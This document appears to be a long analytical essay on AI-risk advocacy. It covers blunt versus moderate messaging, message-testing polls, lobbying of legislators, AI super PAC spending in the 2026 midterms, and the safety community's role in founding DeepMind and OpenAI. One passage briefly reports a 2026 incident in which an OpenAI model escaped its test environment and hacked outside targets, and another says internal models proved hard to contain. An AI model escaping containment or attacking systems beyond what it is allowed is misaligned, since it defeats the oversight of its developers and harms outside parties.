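In the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares said the test was whether people had named the main danger as they saw it. He did not want everyone to sound as alarmed as he does. People fail the test if they fear superintelligence but talk about terrorists making bioweapons, or if they think the danger is large but say that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention. A reader who disagreed with Soares on many things still agreed that people should find a position they can state without embarrassment, for example that the risk is real and society should do more about it.

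Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, agreed that people shouldn't sound ashamed. But he thought it was a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when it isn't obvious to the listener. The listener may wonder whether the speaker thinks they're an idiot, and may not feel free to ask for reasons. Shlegeris also thought Soares's stories showed which beliefs officials will accept, not how people should express them.

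### How did legislators react to blunt warnings?

Soares's best story is about a dinner with an elected official. He had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest thing any of them said was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity and that this could start within three years. This is only one anecdote, and Soares couldn't name the official. He also said that members of Congress had praised his book privately but would not endorse it publicly, so some politicians apparently feel the same pressure as the policy workers.

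Leahy and Alfour have since tried their approach on a larger scale through the nonprofit ControlAI. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meetings with British legislators from late 2024 to May 2025. One in three agreed to support a public campaign that acknowledged an extinction risk and called for regulation of the most powerful AI systems. People had told ControlAI at the outset that legislators would never support such strong wording.

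García Martínez spoke bluntly about extinction risk but was careful about how to build up to it. Opening with "AI poses an extinction risk" invites the question "How so?", which a young adviser from a campaign group may struggle to answer convincingly. Showing legislators the 2023 extinction statement and its signatories worked better. Most of the legislators (80–85%) were only somewhat familiar with AI, and one staff member said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, so the briefings also avoided jargon.

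The prediction that no legislator would sign was clearly wrong. It is harder to say whether bluntness worked better than a moderate message would have, because ControlAI didn't try both on similar groups. Legislators who accept a 45-minute briefing are probably more open to the subject than those who don't. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members and staff of the US Congress since mid-2025, but that figure doesn't show how many were persuaded.

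Alfour (2026) concluded in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that most policymakers had never heard about extinction risk, but that think tanks behaved as if policymakers had heard the argument and needed persuading. The British meetings partly support him. By April 2026, some American legislators were raising such fears themselves. Participants in a congressional roundtable discussed existential worries as well as chatbots handling government data and AI-made pornography, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026).

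*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is a small test of whether blunt talk backfires with an audience. Kestin and Soares surveyed people at Harvard before and after Soares spoke for 13 minutes and answered objections for about 35. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 29 raised their estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

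These people had chosen to attend a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they answered again right after it, when they may have felt some pressure to agree. Still, the survey suggests that a blunt talk needn't put newcomers off, at least if they were curious enough to come.

### Which messages move the public?

Talking about extinction seems to be a poor way to get the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers suggested that existential risk ranked last because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have nothing in their own lives that resembles an AI takeover.

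The 1983 film *The Day After* got many people to take the danger of nuclear war seriously, which is hard for this theory to explain. Trippenbach and colleagues replied that people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If that is why the film worked, warnings about AI might also work better once people have seen a real example of the danger.

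Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants to make responsible AI a public priority. The foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. According to Transformer, extinction again ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. AI as a whole ranked below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. Concern about AI may have risen since. In a June 2026 poll of 15 countries covered by GZERO Media (2026), just over a third of people put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, but the poll used a different question.

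A trial by Social Change Lab, a British research group, measured willingness to act instead of concern. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a tech founder on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the trial, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms in March 2026. On an index (not a percentage) of how well each harm mobilised people, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Job losses did very well in one of the two tests and only moderately in the other, but extinction came last in both.

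The same post claims that Seismic found concern about loss of control had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same survey as evidence that it held steady at about 60%. The figures may come from different questions, but the supposed fall is not good evidence that warnings about extinction have backfired.

Both message tests came before the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment where the company was testing it and hacked outside targets, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on American focus groups in which people turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. In July, the script supported its warnings about catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals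 found that fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers told the Hugging Face story instead, and participants no longer dismissed the future risks as implausible. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

The script worked best when it began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described the incident, then future catastrophes, and ended with proposed rules. The researchers also changed other parts of the script between rounds, and focus groups are small, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. But the result fits the theory about nuclear war and suggests that mentioning extinction works better in the middle of a message than at the start.

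In the July groups, people supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The final list included government tests of AI systems, incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Advocates who want only measures like these may therefore not need to mention extinction. They do need to mention it if they want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, because worries about jobs or electricity bills don't justify one.

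### Should AI safety groups join other people's causes?

Alex McCoy and John Sherman think the AI safety community should ally with people who have these nearer worries. McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions for Humans First, expects Congress to legislate on AI and organised constituencies to shape the result. The community will never have as much money as the industry, so he wants it to find allies with other kinds of power. Sherman, who now runs the AI Risk Network, worries most about extinction but says "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants advocates to approach parents, opponents of data centres and anyone else with a complaint about AI.

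In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argues that the founders of such a movement would soon lose control of it. People join movements for simple, lasting demands, such as leaving the European Union, but useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. Leicht thinks a movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level would by 2025 have been stuck with an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count road deaths. A fall in the risk of extinction is not visible in the same way, so members would drift towards causes with clearer victories, such as stopping a data centre.

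Leicht also thinks organised support can be worth less than spontaneous support. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, in his view because the opposition looked genuine. He argues that if AI safety funders had paid to create that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as fake. When protesters behave badly, opponents will also blame the experts, especially if both get money from the same donors. He prefers separate groups of young people, workers or artists, for example, each with a narrow cause, and praises Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

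Some evidence supports Leicht's fear that extinction will drop out of public messaging. The Future of Life Institute has warned about extinction for years but did not mention it when announcing its 2026 advertising campaign. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* also found little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, opponents of data centres and researchers who study superintelligence.

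Senator Bernie Sanders is the best counterexample. He is a leader of the populist opposition to AI companies, and he met Soares and Yudkowsky at MIRI's office in February 2026. He was later reportedly planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Sanders had other grievances, but he adopted the community's central demand. Leicht, however, worries about what survives when legislators start bargaining, and a bill that is only planned hasn't reached that stage.

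The forum post on extinction messages cites a British precedent for broadening a narrow cause. Campaigning after the death of Molly Russell, a girl who had seen harmful content on Instagram, helped produce the Online Safety Act, which the government later extended to AI chatbots. That extension covered other harms to users, so it does not show that a child-safety law would grow to cover a danger nobody has experienced.

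Even organisations that want blunt warnings set limits. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman just over two weeks after hiring him, over clips in which he talked about burning down the labs. It objected to words that could sound like a call for violence. It can't have minded him saying that AI might kill everyone, since it had published the extinction statement itself. This also illustrates Leicht's point about blame, because the center had to answer for remarks Sherman had made on a podcast.

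### Should company staff speak out or leave?

Leahy and Gabe hoped in 2023 that safety staff at AGI companies would publicly call for a halt. In September 2026, some staff began to warn the public. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk.

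Hubinger's statement shows that people can be blunt without exaggerating, though "10%" is easier to use as a slogan than the second half of the statement. Warnings like Coxon's are also harder to dismiss as advertising than warnings from company heads.

Yoshua Bengio went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), urging safety-minded staff to resign. Shlegeris had made a related point in 2025, when he said he thought the presence of so many safety people at AI companies undermined their warnings more than disagreements over whether the risk was 25% or 90%. An outsider may reasonably doubt that a technology is so dangerous if the people who say so are helping to build it.

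The argument for staying is that employees see models the public doesn't. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought this was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. If every worried employee had taken Bengio's advice in October, outsiders would probably know less about those models.

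## Did speaking publicly create organised opposition?

Organised opposition to AI safety grew after 2023, as defenders of the quiet approach had predicted. But opponents responded to that year's open letters mostly with essays, and began spending large sums only when legislators proposed binding laws. Some of the sharpest early criticism targeted the community's private network in Washington. In the November 2026 midterm elections, the industry's main political fund lost its biggest races, though fear of AI itself probably decided few of them.

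### Who attacked the AI safety community in 2023?

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a loose online movement that wants technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. The name is a play on effective altruism. Its founders, writing under pseudonyms such as Beff Jezos, published their first statements in 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. The AI safety community wasn't running a public campaign then, so the movement can't have begun as a backlash against one.

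In 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, became a powerful ally of accelerationism. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* came out on 6 June, a week after the extinction statement, and dismissed the fear that AI would kill everyone. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October, listed "existential risk", along with sustainability and tech ethics, among the names for a long campaign against technology, and included Beff Jezos among its "patron saints". The June essay is the clearest sign that publicity provoked opponents, because it was a response to people who had just drawn press attention to the danger.

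Three days before the manifesto, *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for fellows to work on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told the newspaper that the fellows could steer Congress towards distant dangers and rules that suited the leading AI companies. In December *Politico* reported that RAND, which Open Philanthropy also funded, had played a part in Biden's executive order on AI.

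These articles were about the AI safety community's efforts to exert influence privately. Speaking publicly can't have caused a complaint that influence was hidden, though the sudden interest in AI probably made newspapers more likely to cover the story. People had worked privately partly to avoid controversy, but working this way became controversial.

### What did opponents argue?

Andreessen mainly argued that delaying AI would mean losing its benefits. If AI can speed up medicine, people it would have saved will die because of the delay, and his manifesto called such deaths "a form of murder".

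This argument depends on how large the risk of extinction is and whether delay would reduce it. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.0075 percentage points (600,000 ÷ 8 billion). Even if AI could prevent every death, the break-even point would be only 0.75 points. Anyone who thinks the risk is substantial and that delay reduces it should therefore accept a delay. Andreessen thought the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity was a "category error", and on that view a delay would lead to more deaths without making anyone safer.

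Another argument is that American rules would bind American companies while China caught up. Leading the Future, the industry's largest super PAC, said its mission was to keep the United States ahead, in a launch statement reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). (A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.) The argument is a serious objection to a pause in one country, but a weaker one to rules that only require companies to report accidents or publish safety plans, since these needn't slow a large developer much.

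Opponents also suspected large companies of wanting regulation to keep out competitors. Andreessen used the economists' story of "Baptists and bootleggers", in which Baptists sincerely support a ban on alcohol and bootleggers support it because they profit from illegal sales. Here the Baptists are people who really fear AI, and the bootleggers are company heads like Sam Altman, who had asked the Senate for a licensing system.

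People can share the complaint about secretive funding whatever their view of AI, since citizens have good reason to want to know who pays the people advising on their laws. Open Philanthropy replied that it had no active role in choosing or placing Horizon's fellows. That addresses the suspicion of direct control, but not the worry that one donor's priorities were shaping who advised Congress.

### Why did AI companies fight SB 1047?

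California's SB 1047 was the first big legislative test of these arguments. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued developers over catastrophes such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

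OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. They said it would punish developers for what other people did with their models and discourage companies from sharing models openly. OpenAI also argued that rules on catastrophic risk should be left to the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, then said the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs.

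This line-up fits poorly with the bootlegger theory, because most of the large companies that the bill would supposedly protect opposed it. It also suggests that the companies objected more to binding rules than to public warnings about risk. Altman and Demis Hassabis had signed the extinction statement fifteen months before the bill passed, yet their companies opposed a law meant to prevent the kind of catastrophe they had warned about.

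The legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities in August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and so would have exempted a small model that made dangerous decisions.

### How did the fight reach Washington?

In July 2024 the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. That month, Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump, partly because of his party's stance on technology. The order was one of the main achievements of the AI safety community's quiet work with policymakers, so that approach had drawn opposition too.

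Trump's allies then tried to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing them. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July. Supporters tried to attach a similar measure to a defence bill that autumn, and when that failed, Trump ordered the Justice Department in December to challenge state AI laws in court.

Leading the Future launched on 25 August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate vote and about ten weeks after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others had promised it more than $100 million. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025) reports that the group planned to fight what it saw as unnecessary regulation. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes its aim as blocking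 state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

In November 2025 the group's advocacy arm, Build American AI, began a $10 million campaign for a national policy that would override state laws. Its director, Nathan Leamer, said there was "broad public demand" for a uniform approach, according to CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). Fifty different sets of rules would burden companies, especially small ones, but cancelling state laws before Congress has passed its own leaves companies with hardly any rules. By October 2026 Hashim and Irwin judged that position untenable.

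### Was it the warnings or the bills?

| Opposition | Date | What had happened shortly before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First e/acc essays | 2022 | No public campaign on AI risk |
| Andreessen's essay and manifesto | June and October 2023 | Both open letters, and Altman's request for licensing |
| *Politico*'s articles on funding | October and December 2023 | Years of private work in Washington, and Biden's order |
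| Campaign against SB 1047 | 2024 | The bill's introduction |
| Attempts to override state laws | From May 2025 | Many state AI bills, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
| Leading the Future | August 2025 | The RAISE Act's passage in the legislature, and the defeat of the ban on state laws |

Leading the Future appeared 27 months after the extinction statement. If warnings alone had been enough to provoke the industry, it would probably have organised sooner. The group's founders also had a precedent that was unrelated to extinction. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces this kind of group to Fairshake, which the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to punish candidates who wanted to regulate it. An industry facing expensive rules may well organise like this whatever reasons people give for them.

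Warnings did sometimes draw criticism directly. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the systems his company was building. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". But even here Sacks linked the warning to laws, blaming the company in the same post for a "state regulatory frenzy".

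Defenders of the quiet approach could answer that publicity led to the bills, and so indirectly to the backlash. They would have some evidence, since the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement and its political arm later co-sponsored SB 1047. In that case, the backlash was a response to the attempt to pass laws, and a quiet campaign for the same laws would have faced opposition from much the same companies. Insiders could have avoided the fight only by settling for voluntary promises or measures the industry didn't mind.

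### How much did each side spend on the midterms?

A rival network called Public First (no relation to the pollster) launched a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm $40 million on condition that the money not go towards elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates they saw as friendly to the industry. Guardrails Alliance's donors include tech workers and teachers' unions.

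Published totals for the election differ because they count different things. Sledge covers only the two main networks' spending in the primaries. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) covers all AI-focused super PACs in both the primaries and the general election. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses a tracker run by the writer Molly White. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) also counts the cryptocurrency industry's spending.

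| Total | What it includes |
| --- | --- |
| $50.7 million (Sledge) | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only |
| $72.3 million (Gage) | All AI-focused super PACs, as of 6 November |
| $79 million (Stan) | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races |
| $250 million (White) | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together |

The two lowest totals differ by $21.6 million, which is roughly what the main networks spent on the general election plus what smaller groups spent all year. White puts cryptocurrency spending at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI and matches the $79 million from the same tracker. The two AI totals still differ by about $7 million, probably because they use different lists of committees.

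By Gage's count, the industry side spent $27.9 million and the groups favouring regulation spent $44.4 million, about 60% more. Leading the Future says it has raised more than $140 million (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*), but its election spending and remaining cash total only about $50 million. The larger figure probably includes pledges and money for issue advertising. Brockman also withdrew a $25 million donation in the autumn after OpenAI employees objected.

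Some of the pro-regulation side's advantage came from inside the industry, as employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also gave money. This lends some new support to the bootlegger theory, because Anthropic is a large developer paying to promote rules for its own market, but the theory doesn't explain why OpenAI's staff would oppose their own president.

### What did the money achieve?

The biggest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where one of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million, which is two-fifths of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

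Bores came second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future therefore kept one author of an AI law out of Congress without gaining an ally. Its attack on Bores may have frightened other legislators, as such attacks are meant to do. But they could also see that his bill had brought him nearly twice as much money in support as in opposition.

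After that race the networks became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, with a total of $4.8 million according to press reports or $3.2 million according to the filings Gage used. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The group's candidates in two competitive House races, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost.

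Most of its winners had safe seats, and White points out that backing sure winners inflates a super PAC's win rate. Fairshake, for example, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, the groups attacking the industry's allies, targeted ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. Tomorrow Together targeted six and Guardrails Alliance five, with both targeting Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, and many of them might have lost anyway, since Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles whom Leading the Future had backed and who faced a democratic socialist.

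The results followed candidates' party much more closely than their positions on AI policy. Gage names four Democrats whom Public First supported, and all four won. Of the five Republicans it supported, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. If voters had been voting on AI safety, they would have had no reason to treat the two groups so differently. Fairshake, whose campaign had nothing to do with AI risk, also lost three of its four competitive general-election races, all with Republican candidates.

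One of the winning Democrats was Wiener, the author of SB 1047, who will represent San Francisco in Congress. Pelosi, who had opposed his bill, was giving up the seat. The seat was safe for Democrats, so his victory is weak evidence of the national mood, but writing the bill clearly hadn't ended his career.

### Did voters reject AI or data centres?

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, gave the clearest result of the night. Voters opposed them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Gage names Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only win, though Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counts two. Seven months earlier, Port Washington, Wisconsin, had held the country's first such referendum, according to Katzenberger's *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* (2026). People in communities that hold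 these votes are likely to be angry already, so the 41 measures aren't a representative sample of the country.

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But in the network's October poll, only 3% had named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. As in earlier polls on AI, far more people expressed concern when asked about the issue than ranked it first. Reason also reports that Democrats who advertised against data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republican candidates had turned against data centres too, which left the Democrats with less to attack. Campaigns may also have tried the message in harder races.

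People who oppose data centres mostly give local reasons. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports Gallup surveys from that spring in which 71% of respondents opposed having one nearby. Half of the opponents mentioned resources such as water and energy, about a fifth mentioned quality of life, and about a fifth mentioned economic costs such as higher bills. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI itself.

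The timing fits these explanations. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) found that opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between the spring and summer of 2026. Over that period, the share expecting AI to affect the country badly barely changed (42%, then 39%), and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it stayed at about 68%. If growing fear of AI had caused the rise in opposition, those figures should have risen too. Frequent users of AI were also about as opposed to local data centres as people who never used it, although they were much more hopeful about the technology.

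A survey of 2,007 adults in August gives some evidence on the other side. Most supported building data centres for online banking or video streaming, but support fell when the purpose was training AI models, according to ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026). Data centres for banking also use water and electricity, so some of the hostility does seem to be about AI. That hostility could still come from dislike of job losses or of the companies rather than fear of extinction.

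All of these surveys came before September, when fear of extinction appears to have risen, so worry about AI risk may have mattered more in November than they suggest. But *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) lists high prices, the war in Iran and the usual swing against the president's party as reasons to expect a Democratic victory anyway. No survey isolates the effect of worry about AI risk on votes, but it was probably small. Its effect on the campaigns was larger, because people worried about AI risk supplied much of the money that countered Leading the Future.

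### Has the issue split by party?

Republican and Democratic voters still agree more than they disagree about AI. The Annenberg survey found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate it. 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed local data centres. Before the election, New York, with a Democratic governor, and Texas, with a Republican one, had both paused permits for large data centres.

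In Congress, the parties differ sharply on data centres but not on AI more generally. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member's record from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) on five topics. Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, but the averages were close on the other four topics, which included safety and regulation. Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were boosters, but that means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who won were boosters too.

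Campaign advertising was much more partisan. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found Democratic advertisements about holding tech companies to account in 136 federal and governors' races, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against big technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message. Most of the advertisements were about the cost of living or corruption, and only some warned that AI was dangerous.

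A few politicians campaigned on the danger of AI. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI, which he described as "the existential crisis of our time". His Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, lost despite about $1 million of support from a pro-AI group. The industry's money didn't always go to opponents of regulation. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

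The election may nevertheless push the parties apart on AI. Public First had tried to build support in both, but most of the Republicans it backed won't be in the next Congress. Democrats have learned that they can attack AI companies without obvious harm to themselves. Hashim expects Leading the Future to return in 2028 with a much more partisan plan.

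## Did private outreach help start the AGI companies?

People who feared advanced AI helped found DeepMind, and later both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders funded opposite sides of the fight over AI laws in the 2026 midterms. Critics conclude that by explaining AI risk to rich and talented insiders, the AI safety community produced the race it was trying to prevent.

The charge combines three claims: that the community inspired the founders, that it supplied money or people, and that without it the companies would have started later or never. There is good evidence for the first two, but it is much less clear that AGI would be many years further away without the community. Some of the inspiration came from popular books, which supports the old fear of publicity.

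### How did DeepMind meet its first investor?

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, told TIME that he first predicted a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a popular book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was enthusiastic about the prospect. Legg then wrote a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines, which won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian arm of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI).

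He took the institute's worries seriously but disagreed about what to do. In a 2009 blog post, he said that relying on one tightly controlled project to build a provably safe AGI would almost certainly fail. He preferred a parent organisation that would fund several promising teams, then concentrate on safety once one of them made serious progress.

DeepMind found its first investor through the institute's network. Sebastian Mallaby tells the story in *The Infinity Machine*, his 2026 history of the company. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, Legg took Demis Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI, and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky introduced them both to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. DeepMind raised £2 million, £1.4 million of it from Thiel, according to *DeepMind and Google*.

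Thiel, however, wanted AGI sooner and was not investing out of fear. At the 2009 summit, he had said he worried less about a robot uprising than about superhuman AI taking too long to arrive. The community gave DeepMind access to him, but Hassabis might have reached him anyway. Business Insider reports that Hassabis told the *New York Times* he had spent a year preparing for the meeting. He planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess.

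The founders of Vicarious, another AI company, also had links to the Singularity Summit. Thiel's venture fund and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, helped the company raise $15 million in 2012. But Vicarious never became a leading AGI developer, so backing from this network wasn't enough to start a race.

The safety-minded investors backed DeepMind after Thiel did. One was Jaan Tallinn, who had made his fortune from Skype and later co-founded the Future of Life Institute. A four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in 2009 had convinced him that AI was dangerous. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), he said his strategy was to try to "displace money that doesn't care". Tallinn joined DeepMind's board, but his fund owned only about 1% of the company.

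Elon Musk bought shares in DeepMind to stay informed about AI's progress, according to AI Business' *Elon Musk Invested in DeepMind to Keep an Eye on AI's Progress* (2017). He also bragged about the investment to Google's co-founder Larry Page. This may have helped prompt Google to buy DeepMind in 2014, according to LessWrong's *Book review* of Mallaby's history.

### What led Altman and Musk to start OpenAI?

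Sam Altman's writing shows the influence of both a published book and private contacts. In a February 2015 blog post, which Senator Blumenthal later quoted to him, Altman recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. In the second part, he thanked the people who had read his drafts, including Dario Amodei, Open Philanthropy's leader Holden Karnofsky, and MIRI's then executive director Luke Muehlhauser.

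At that point Altman wanted governments to regulate superhuman AI. On 25 May he emailed Musk that he thought almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if so, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". To arrive at this plan, he had to both fear AI and believe that nobody could stop it. Much of the AI safety community also believed that it could not be stopped.

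Musk tried to buy DeepMind months before Bostrom's book came out, so the book can't have started his worries. In April 2026 he testified in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. Fortune (2026) reports that he traced the company to an insult from Page, who had called him a "specieist" for putting human survival ahead of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports his testimony that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time.

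Musk had tried private outreach himself. In Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial*, he says he focused more on AI after meetings with President Obama and Google failed to address its risks. He gave this testimony eleven years later, while suing OpenAI. The company's lawyers disputed how much safety had mattered to him, and one told the jury that what he cares about is "Elon Musk being at the top" (Michigan Public, 2026). The 2015 emails are better evidence, and they show at least that Altman expected an argument about Google to appeal to Musk.

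In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico, closed to the press, that brought AI researchers together with people worried about superintelligence, including Musk. It led to that month's open letter and to a $10 million donation from Musk for safety research. The conference may also have strengthened Musk's interest in AI, and people in the field sometimes say that OpenAI began there, but Altman made his proposal more than four months later and did not base it on anything from the conference.

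Another private meeting has a clearer link to OpenAI. DeepMind invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman to a meeting of its safety board, held at Musk's company SpaceX. They heard DeepMind's plans, and both later backed OpenAI. Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt double-crossed. He had hoped to gather the best researchers in a single careful project, but a meeting intended to keep DeepMind safe had informed the founders of a competitor.

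In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Mallaby's account supports the claim about DeepMind. Altman's other claims are harder to check, and it suited him to share responsibility for AGI with one of his harshest critics. Yudkowsky published most of his arguments online, so even if Altman was right, private outreach was only part of Yudkowsky's influence.

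### What did Open Philanthropy get for $30 million?

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, and the foundation said it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. The grant can't have caused OpenAI's founding, fifteen months earlier, but it was probably more than a fifth of the donations OpenAI received. OpenAI later said that Musk had given less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million.

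The community also supplied the companies with researchers. Amodei and Paul Christiano, both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, worked at OpenAI. In 2017 they and several colleagues, including Legg at DeepMind, published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour was better. Christiano wanted to make AI do what people intend. The method later helped turn language models into chatbots that people wanted to use, including ChatGPT.

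Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it later that year and was one of four directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days. Toner and most of the others who had voted against him lost their seats. A safety-minded donor could get people onto the board, but the board's legal power had little effect once the staff and the main investor opposed it.

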